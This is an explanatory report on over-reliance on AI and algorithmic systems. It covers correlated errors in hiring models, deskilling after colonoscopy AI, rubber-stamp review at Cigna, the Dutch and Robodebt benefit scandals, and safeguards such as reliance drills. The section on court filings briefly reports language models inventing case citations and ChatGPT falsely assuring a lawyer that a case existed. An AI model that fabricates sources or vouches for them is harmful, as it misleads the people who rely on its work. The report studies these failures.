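Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies, so progress may be making the leading models' remaining errors more alike. Some of this agreement comes from the questions rather than a flaw the models share. Some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer, and if the official answer is itself a mistake, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

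The researchers then simulated hiring with 20 models, which rated 60 real résumés against 30 real job adverts. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used one model, 75% would have got none, since every firm would have picked the same quarter. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuitable, and every firm would have been right to reject them.

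Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the stage of development at which models become alike. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then use post-training to teach it to follow instructions and answer well. Bone and colleagues tested ten open models from different developers before and after post-training. For each of 760 invented vacancies in 76 occupations, a model chose which of two invented candidates to call back. They varied one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest race, gender and age, and repeated every choice 20 times. They counted that candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half of the time.

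Post-training raised the rate of systemic exclusion from 5.6% to 17.3%. The rate would have been about 1% if each model had chosen between the two candidates by coin toss, and about 50% if all ten models had been identical. These are rates of losing a two-person contest, so 17.3% is not an estimate of how many people would be left without work.

Most of the increase reflects agreement about qualifications. How well a candidate's skills, degree and past job titles matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% after post-training. Models that judge candidates better will agree more often, and it is not unjust for a weaker candidate to lose to a stronger one nine times out of ten.

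Post-training lowered the callback rate for older candidates relative to younger ones by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with declines in eight of the ten model families. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of candidates over 40 and 14.5% of equally qualified candidates under 40. The effects of race and gender varied more from model to model, and most models slightly favoured Black and female candidates. The researchers could examine versions of one family, Olmo, from partway through post-training. Its age bias grew mainly at the stage where the model learns from example answers. This stage also improved its judgement of qualifications the most.

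Both studies are simulations. Bone and colleagues used short structured profiles instead of full résumés, and models small enough to run on one chip. Every model received the same instructions, whereas real employers would write their own, which should add some variety to the decisions. Human reviewers might also add variety, but people in the earlier résumé-screening experiment mostly copied a biased system's choices.

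### The case for a shared system

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the fears about exclusion are mostly mistaken. Raghavan proved the 2021 theorem with one co-author, so he knows the risks.

Their main argument is that the number of jobs does not depend on how firms rank people. The calculation in which 41.8% of applicants fail everywhere assumes that every employer keeps a fixed pass mark, even if its posts stay empty. In practice, an employer whose favourite candidates have gone elsewhere moves down the list. With three candidates and two jobs, one person will be out of work whether or not the firms share a ranking, though using different rankings changes who that person is.

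It is also unclear whether a shared system is more likely to shut out a whole social group. A single algorithm may have an extreme bias that ten different ones would be unlikely to share. But separate algorithms can also leave people jobless, because someone who comes second on every list gets no job if each firm has a different favourite. A bias in one shared ranking is also easier to find and correct than one that results from dozens of rankings and the order in which firms hire.

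Candidates can gain from a shared system. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg showed this in a model of a job market in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023). When all firms rank people alike, those who get an offer get one from every firm and can take the job they like best. When firms rank people differently, offers are spread out and many people have to settle for a less attractive employer. The study of correlated errors, which Peng and Garg also worked on, tested their predictions with real language models and 30 firms that each had one job to fill. When all the firms used one model, applicants who found work got the best matches, but applying to 30 firms instead of one only roughly doubled a person's chance of a job. When firms ranked people at random, applying to all 30 multiplied that chance by about seven. Variety in rankings therefore gives more of an advantage to people with the time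 and money to apply widely.

The firms did worst with a single randomly chosen model. They did best when each used one of the newest models. These models agreed with one another more than a random selection did, but the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

Hedden and Raghavan add that the usual comparison is too favourable to human recruiters. The 2021 theorem assumes that recruiters make independent errors, but real recruiters share prejudices, tending to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. The more their errors coincide, the less an applicant gains from a second human opinion. Competition should also limit the damage, since a firm can profit by finding good candidates that a shared system overlooks. In a related model where firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the total value of the hires is at least half of the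 best possible.

A shared system can also combine many separate estimates. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a hiring market with 1,000 candidates in which each firm had its own noisy estimate of every candidate's value. Firms hired better people when each used its own estimate than when all used the same one, and they did best when all used the average of the estimates. But someone has to produce the separate estimates first, and few competing employers would pay to do that for one another. Hedden and Raghavan concede that the idea may not be practical.

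The objection to shared systems that Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously concerns learning. An employer that never hires people with a career gap cannot discover that it underrates them, and if the whole market shares one system, no other employer is likely to discover it either. Hedden and Raghavan proved a version of this for repeated choices between two options, where everyone picks whichever has done better so far. Over a long enough period, several groups that keep their own records are more likely to identify the better option than one large group sharing a record. In a simulated job market with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate systems again did better than an ordinary shared one. With a shared system that pooled all the firms' initial information, employers made the best hires and learned about as much as they did with separate systems.

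The argument about the number of jobs is convincing on total unemployment but weaker on how long the same person stays unemployed. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will update its ranking as people gain experience or qualifications. But the pymetrics system kept an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor session could hurt a person's job search for most of a year. A rule that let people retake the games sooner would deal with much of that problem without requiring employers to use different vendors.

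The argument also fails where places are not limited. If every hospital uses software that misses a certain kind of tumour, a patient who seeks a second opinion may get the same wrong answer, and no other patient benefits from the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

### Shared models in finance

In banking, the timing of errors matters as well as their number. Suppose ten banks each use a credit model with a 5% chance in any year of badly underestimating how many borrowers will default. The expected number of banks making this error is 0.5 a year, whether the models are separate or shared. But the chance that at least five banks make it in the same year is about 0.006% if the models fail independently, and 5% if all ten banks use one model. Losses at one bank hurt its shareholders, but simultaneous losses at five can also cut off credit across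 the economy. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system as a whole, warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that common weaknesses in widely used AI models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit, much as lenders collectively did before the 2008 crisis. It also warned that trading systems built on similar models could take similar positions and make a market shock worse. The committee presented these as risks to monitor as adoption grows, and did not claim that AI had already caused such an episode.

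## What happens inside an organisation that comes to depend on a system?

A bank that finds a fault in its credit model can go back to judging loans itself if its staff still know how. It also needs somebody with the time and authority to question the model, and managers who listen when that person finds a problem. An organisation can lose all three over years of depending on a system, though researchers have measured the loss of skill far more carefully than the other two.

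### Do people lose the skill?

The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software at the end of 2021 to mark suspicious growths. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months afterwards. The same 19 doctors carried them out, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

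The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

The study was observational, and other things changed besides the software. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also asked whether doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, or had just changed their habits. The two centres with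 the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which tends to happen by chance after an unusually good period. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as often after the change as before, so any extra misses were probably mostly small growths.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials that made this software popular may have overstated its benefit. The centres found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations on days when the software was on. A trial comparing those days with days when it was off would show a gain of 2.9 percentage points, even though detection with the software was 3.1 points lower than before it arrived. Wang and Baiocchi warned of this distortion, but it applies here only if the software caused the fall in detection.

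*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in Norway. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

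| | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors (any adenoma) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, however, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss.

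Pedersen and colleagues attribute the different results to timing. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Reliance may therefore be a habit that fades once the software has gone. Other differences could also have affected the results. AI had not helped the experienced Norwegians, so they had little reason to rely on it, and the Norwegian study's measure left out the smallest polyps. The less experienced doctors had an average of 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could hide some lost skill. Together, the two studies suggest that a large, lasting loss of skill in this task is unlikely, but a smaller loss could persist while the software is in use.

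Looking for polyps is also only one kind of skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2014 study of airline pilots by Casner and colleagues, which found that cockpit automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, work out what had failed and decide what to do next. Bainbridge expected operators to need these abilities when automation breaks down, and they have more in common with judging a loan or a benefit claim than with scanning a video image.

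People who are still learning may have more to lose. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Two of the experiments were on fractions. In the larger one, some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had used the sidebar version solved 71% of these, compared with 77% in the control group. The earlier fractions experiment found a bigger gap (57% compared with 74%), but its exclusion rules probably left more weak participants in the AI group than in the control group.

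How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. The 61% who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. Participants chose their own approach, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people in each group, although the groups had done about equally well on a pretest. Participants also had little reason to learn fractions, because their pay did not depend on right answers and the session took 15 minutes.

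*Brainrot* (2026) describes a similar result closer to paid work. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn something new with or without AI help. Those with AI help understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used the AI passively. They were not significantly faster.

Employers may not see the gap between how well people work with AI and how well they work without it, because they usually judge assisted work. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Predictions based on the assisted phase overestimated how well those who had asked for help would do alone. An employer could similarly overestimate people if it used assisted work to choose who must cope when a system fails.

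### When does losing a skill matter?

Nobody needs to mourn every lost skill, and an employer may be right to let one go. The cost depends on how often people have to work without the system. Suppose a clinic detects growths in a share u of examinations before it adopts AI, and that its doctors' unaided rate later slips to v. With AI they detect a share a. If the clinic uses AI in a share x of its examinations, it comes out ahead when

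x·a + (1 − x)·v > u, or x > (u − v) / (a − v)

If AI raises detection from 40% to 55%, roughly the gain in the colonoscopy trial that Sánchez reviewed, and unaided detection falls to 34%, the clinic's overall detection rate still rises as long as it uses AI in more than 29% of examinations. With the Polish figures, the overall rate would not rise at any level of use, because the rate with AI was below the original rate without it. Whether the software improves detection in ordinary use therefore matters at least as much as whether it erodes skill.

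The formula does not account for the system disappearing or going wrong for everyone at once. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case at a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. For seven years its accountants had used a program to calculate depreciation on clients' buildings and machines, a task in which the national accounting and tax rules conflict. The firm then dropped the program to simplify its IT. Experienced accountants found that they could no longer do the calculations by hand, and had to relearn them on the job.

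Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people and found a self-reinforcing cycle in accountants' reliance on a program. The program removed a tedious task, so the accountants stopped following its steps and checked its results only roughly. As their knowledge faded, doing the work by hand became harder, and they needed the program more. Neither they nor their managers noticed the loss of knowledge while the program kept working. The accountants remained responsible for figures they no longer fully understood.

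The study covers one firm and relies on what people remembered, with no test of anyone's skill from before the program. The program was ordinary rule-based software, which suggests that the loop can occur without AI. Relearning was laborious but possible, partly because some of the staff had once known how to do the work. An organisation whose staff all joined after automation would lack that earlier knowledge.

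### Who is responsible for the decision?

The accountants had at least once been able to do the work they signed off. In other arrangements, a person is formally in charge of a decision but has never had a real chance to make it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the result a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, even with little control over it, and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

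One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A control-room light went out when the system signalled a valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The valve had stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening. Public accounts blamed operator error, though a presidential commission also found fault with the operators' training and the plant's procedures.

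The same position can arise in an office without anyone intending it. An organisation buys a system and keeps a person to approve each recommendation, because the law or its own policy requires one. The system works quickly, so managers raise the number of cases per reviewer. If a proper review takes five minutes, one person can carry out 96 in an eight-hour day. A reviewer with 400 cases can examine 24% of them and must approve the rest unexamined. Even without any automation bias, this reviewer accepts at least 76% of the system's wrong advice, almost as much as Team A in the earlier example. Every case is still recorded as the reviewer's decision.

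Fear of blame can also push reviewers towards agreement. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, said that a doctor who overrules an AI system and turns out to be wrong has to defend that choice, so agreeing may feel safer. Sánchez notes, however, that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, as well as for ignoring a right one. He cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports that the body handling negligence claims for the NHS in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

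#### Cigna's claim denials

The best-known allegation of mass sign-off concerns Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Its PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") software compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis code. In March 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors were using it to deny claims without opening patients' files. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." The doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Becker's summary, *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

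At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full-time for the two months. Doctors could not have read the files for that many denials without a far larger staff, so if the figures are right, the lack of review was built into the process rather than a lapse by individual doctors.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. When customers sued, it called the suit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services go through PxDx, as Hilton reported in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. The defence has some merit, because a doctor who spends five minutes on a claim may add nothing if its codes do not match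 a published rule. But in that case the rule has made the decision, and the doctor's signature only makes it look like a medical judgement.

The customers' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, but its doctors signed off denials in batches. The suit also claims that about 80% of the denials that customers appealed were reversed, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). Even if that is accurate, the error rate among all denials could be much lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

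In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd, of the federal court in Sacramento, let part of the case against Cigna go ahead. Courthouse News reported that the surviving claims included breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. The judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Three of the six plaintiffs also lost some claims after Cigna submitted evidence that PxDx had not denied their treatment, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reported. Patients who receive a denial letter often cannot tell whether software was involved, which makes the process hard to challenge.

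In August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under the timetable in *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the plaintiffs would ask the court by 29 October to let them represent other customers, and the trial was set for 30 November 2027. No court had yet ruled on whether sign-off by Cigna's doctors amounted to a review.

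#### Court filings with invented citations

A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court personally vouches for it, and the other side has a strong reason to look up the cases it cites. Even so, lawyers keep submitting cases that language models have invented. In the first widely known example, a New York judge in 2023 fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over decisions that ChatGPT had made up, which they had cited in a suit against the airline Avianca. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its assurance that it was.

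Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions around the world about material invented by AI. It passed 500 cases in the autumn of 2025, when several more were arriving each day, so the total must now be much higher. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves, and the database includes only cases in which somebody noticed the invented material. It does not measure what share of AI-assisted filings contain errors.

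AI-generated work can go unchecked when it passes between colleagues, as happened in a 2025 dispute with the insurer State Farm. A lawyer at one firm used AI tools to draft an outline and sent it to lawyers at another, K&L Gates, who worked it into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The retired judge overseeing the matter wrote that the brief had almost persuaded him until he looked for the decisions it cited, and he ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

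Some law firms have since changed their rules. Morgan & Morgan, a large US injury firm, warned its more than 1,000 lawyers that they could be fired for using invented citations, after a filing against Walmart cited eight cases that did not exist. It also began requiring lawyers to tick a box in its in-house AI tool to acknowledge the risk. Gordon Rees, another large firm, adopted a policy on checking citations after a similar episode in a bankruptcy case. The Gordon Rees policy seems more useful than the tick-box, which records who is responsible but doesn't make anyone check the citations.

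### Why do organisations ignore the evidence?

An invented citation is easy to expose, but many errors become visible only when someone examines hundreds of cases together, and the people who use a system see one at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from the records company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false, according to Sánchez's review. Doctors and nurses must have seen many false alerts, but they could not tell from any single alert how often the model failed.

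In two government scandals, the evidence did reach people who could have acted on it. Official inquiries have examined both closely enough to distinguish the software's role from other factors.

#### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare. Over more than a decade, it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments, often of tens of thousands of euros. Families lost homes and jobs. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

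From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk-classification model, a program that learned from past cases, to score childcare benefit applications, and staff manually checked those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as an indicator, which was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff doing these checks had no information about why an application had scored highly. The staff therefore could not tell whether a high score reflected a serious warning or the applicant's nationality.

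Managers took some actions that did not require a model. In one operation, the authority stopped payments to about 300 families because they used the same childminding agency, before establishing whether any of them had done anything wrong. Political pressure to pursue fraud had grown after a 2013 scandal over Bulgarian gangs that claimed Dutch benefits.

The consequences were ruinous because the authority read the law as all-or-nothing. Suppose a parent had received €10,000 and should have paid €1,000 towards the childcare, but could prove paying only €600. The parent had to repay the whole €10,000, not an amount in proportion to the missing €400. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

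The tax authority was warned early enough to act. In March 2017 one of its senior legal advisers wrote that it had acted wrongly towards the 300 families and should compensate them. Managers set the memo aside, and parliament did not see it until 2020. The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, reached a similar conclusion in August 2017. The committee blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority.

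Without nationality data, the model would have selected families for investigation more fairly, but those families would still have faced the same all-or-nothing rule. The harm the model itself caused was discrimination in who came under suspicion. The inquiries did not establish how many of the ruined families the model had selected, since others were identified through group investigations.

#### Robodebt

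From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used automated rules, not AI, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held yearly totals. If the welfare and tax records disagreed and the person did not supply payslips or bank statements, the system divided the yearly income by 26 and treated the result as income for every fortnight.

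Averaging annual income across fortnights can create false debts for people whose income varied. Suppose a person earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules). The person earned nothing while claiming, so was entitled to the full A$500. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over the year as A$1,000 a fortnight, which cuts the entitlement to A$50. The system then calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although the person had claimed correctly.

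The software correctly applied a faulty rule. Officials had used averaging before, but staff had also investigated discrepancies and could ask employers for records. The new scheme removed most of that work and left recipients to prove they owed nothing, sometimes for jobs they had held years earlier. Someone who had moved house and never saw the letter could end up with a debt by default.

The law favoured the recipients, unlike in the Netherlands. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to ministers did not make this clear. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. An appeal might have led a higher authority to settle the question for everyone, but because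 the department quietly accepted each defeat, each ruling applied to only one person.

The government had also counted on savings of more than A$1 billion, so officials who raised the legal problem threatened the budget as well as the computer program. The government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, when it conceded a test case. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. In its 2023 report, the royal commission into the scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called it a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

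Automation let the government repeat the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times with little effort. A caseworker making it by hand would have had to face each claimant, just as the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County had to listen to each call. But the same software would have been harmless if it had applied a lawful rule, and the inquiry's findings are mainly about what officials knew and chose not to pursue.

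#### The school strike in Minab

The most serious recent allegation of over-reliance remains unproven. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. In that war, the US military used Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, though many teams may have worked in parallel on targets that officers had reviewed earlier. Newsweek reported in November that press accounts citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November, so it is still unclear whether officers accepted a wrong recommendation or relied on old intelligence that would have misled them even without the software.

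## Which safeguards reduce the risk?

Most of the organisations in these cases employed people who could have stopped the harm, and many safeguards aim to make such people better at noticing errors. Other safeguards change an organisation's procedures or the mix of systems across a market. Researchers have run many experiments on what one person sees on a screen, but very few on organisations or markets.

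### Explanations

Designers often add an explanation to each recommendation, hoping it will help people spot mistakes. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, participants judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school entrance questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong.

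To find the reason, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), asked 200 online participants whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their minds. About half also saw how much each feature of the car contributed to the AI's answer. The AI was right 98% of the time in testing, so the researchers altered its inputs until it was wrong on half of the cars. On average, each participant switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 1.0 times, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times.

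Participants who found the system more transparent switched to its answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. They also rated it as more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with more switches to wrong answers. Among participants who held these attitudes equally strongly, those who found the system more transparent switched to wrong answers less often, but this reduction was smaller than the increase associated with the attitudes.

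However, the researchers controlled who got explanations but not how transparent people found the system. Getting explanations made little difference to how often people made wrong switches. The correlation between the two was 0.105, and chance alone would produce one at least that large in about one in seven samples of 200 people. Participants also rated the system after the task, so those who had often followed it may have called it competent to justify their choices. The experiment is better evidence that explanations did not help than that they did harm.

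Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce over-reliance under some conditions. In five experiments in 2023, 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. When a maze was easy, an explanation made little difference because people could check the answer without it. When a maze was hard, people accepted fewer wrong answers if the explanation made the answer easy to check. Explanations that took effort to understand helped less.

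This fits the earlier illustration, in which checking was worthwhile only if the system erred more than 5% of the time. An explanation that halved the effort of checking would lower that threshold to 2.5%. The worker would then keep checking a system that errs 4% of the time, and final errors would fall from 4% to 0.8%. A link that opens the cited court decision should therefore help a lawyer more than a paragraph about why the case is relevant.

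### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who form their own view before seeing an AI's advice can compare the two. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and chose ingredient swaps that would cut the carbohydrates. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to request it or wait for it. Taken together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it the most, so software companies may be reluctant to keep them. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others.

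Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays, seeing the AI's findings either from the start or only after recording their own provisional findings. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording a provisional answer did not lengthen the task.

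Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the system errs. Suppose that deciding first cuts the acceptance of wrong advice from 80% to 60%, and the acceptance of right advice from 95% to 93%. In a task with two options, the change reduces final errors only if

0.20·e > 0.02·(1 − e), or e > 9.1%

If a system errs 5% of the time, having people decide before they see its answer would cause more mistakes than it prevented. Designs that make people wait also take time, and even 30 extra seconds per case would add more than three hours a day for a reviewer with 400 daily cases.

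Warnings about AI error are a much cheaper safeguard. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, they made people less likely to accept wrong advice, though some still did. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the biased system still shifted people's choices despite a warning about discrimination. A general warning also doesn't show which recommendations are wrong, so people may reject more of the right ones too.

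### Showing less advice

In the second stage of their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues compared designs that give people different amounts of advice. In the most accurate design, the AI judged the statements it was confident about, and people judged the rest after seeing the AI's estimate. Accuracy was about the same when people judged the rest without seeing the estimate. When people had to make every decision, they did significantly better with the estimate than with no help, and a three-level signal, like a traffic light, worked about as well as an exact probability.

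For a single organisation, hiding the advice on uncertain cases may therefore make little difference. It could matter more when several organisations share a system. Suppose two firms share a system that is confident about 70% of applicants. It is wrong about 5% of those applicants and 40% of the rest. Staff err on 30% of the uncertain cases whether or not they see the advice. Those who see it accept 60% of the wrong advice and reject 10% of the correct advice.

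| Who decides the uncertain cases | Each firm's error rate | Both firms wrong about the same applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The system | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Staff who see the system's advice | 12.5% | 8.0% |
| Staff who do not see it | 12.5% | 6.2% |

The last two designs would look the same in each firm's own records, but hiding the advice removes almost a quarter of the shared errors. Staff at the two firms would probably find the same applicants difficult, which would make this reduction smaller. More than half of the remaining shared errors come from the confident cases, which nobody checks, so a firm that adopts this design would need to examine a random sample of those cases.

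A system can also draw attention to a decision without recommending anything. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared this approach with direct recommendations in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. In some games, the software showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it marked the same moments as important but left the choice to the player. Participants also played some games without help.

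"Do this" signals improved the marked move the most, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. "Look here" signals improved the marked move less but led to better play afterwards. They gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of being told the move, but novices gained less from them. Both kinds of signal were better than no help.

Poulidis and colleagues think that players who received the move put in less effort and lost their train of thought. Another possibility is that the advice led players into positions that were too hard for them. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that a strong engine's best move may depend on follow-up moves that a person cannot find.

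The chess software's advice was highly accurate, so the experiment does not show how people respond to wrong advice. A "look here" signal gives people no wrong answer to copy, but it could still cause omission errors if they relax when the system flags nothing, as the breast-screening readers in the British eye-tracking study seem to have done.

### Testing the reviewers

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, suggest that employers plant errors in AI answers to find out how often staff accept bad advice. Companies test employees in a similar way with fake scam emails. An investigator secretly edits an AI tool's answer, or instructs the model to mislead, and sees whether the user notices. The planted error has to be one that the user would have avoided when working alone.

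The investigator must also be able to stop the drill before it does harm. Hunter and colleagues would let doctors suspend drills when the risk is too high, and would run drills for nuclear command only in a training environment. People who fail would first get a warning and later a training course. If many people fail, the organisation should redesign the decision or, in an extreme case, remove the tool. Drills could make staff anxious, teach them to reject good advice, or push them towards AI tools that their employer does not monitor.

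Reliance drills are still a proposal, and the evidence from the closest comparisons is mixed. In a 2025 study of more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health, phishing training reduced failures on simulated scam emails by less than two percentage points. The case for drills is stronger in airport security, where images of fake weapons are inserted into X-ray scans because people more often miss targets that seldom appear. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

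Yin and colleagues' theory suggests that planted errors could also make checking worthwhile for workers again. If the system errs 1% of the time, an employer could raise the error rate workers face back to the 5% threshold by planting errors in about 4% of cases, or roughly four a day for a reviewer with 96 cases. This works only if workers lose as much by missing a planted error as by missing a real one.

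Drills measure a team more reliably than one person. If a reviewer accepts 10 out of 20 planted errors, their true acceptance rate could be from about 27% to 73%. With 400 planted errors spread across a team, the margin is about five points either way, or somewhat more if reviewers differ a lot.

An employer who does not want to deceive staff could ask a second person, who has not seen the recommendation, to decide a random sample of cases. This costs more, and the second person can also be wrong. Tracking total acceptance is cheaper but can backfire, as it did with the freelancers in Almog's study. It is not known whether regularly tracking wrong acceptances reduces over-reliance at work.

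Workload limits are largely untested as a remedy for over-reliance. A limit would stop an employer from giving 400 cases to a reviewer who has time for 96, but it might not improve the reviews that take place. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, payment with immediate feedback helped people reject wrong advice, but extra time did not.

The evidence that accountability helps is older and somewhat better. In a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants had the information they needed to do better. Holding a reviewer with 1.2 seconds per case accountable would only create another moral crumple zone, in which a person is blamed for errors they had little chance to prevent.

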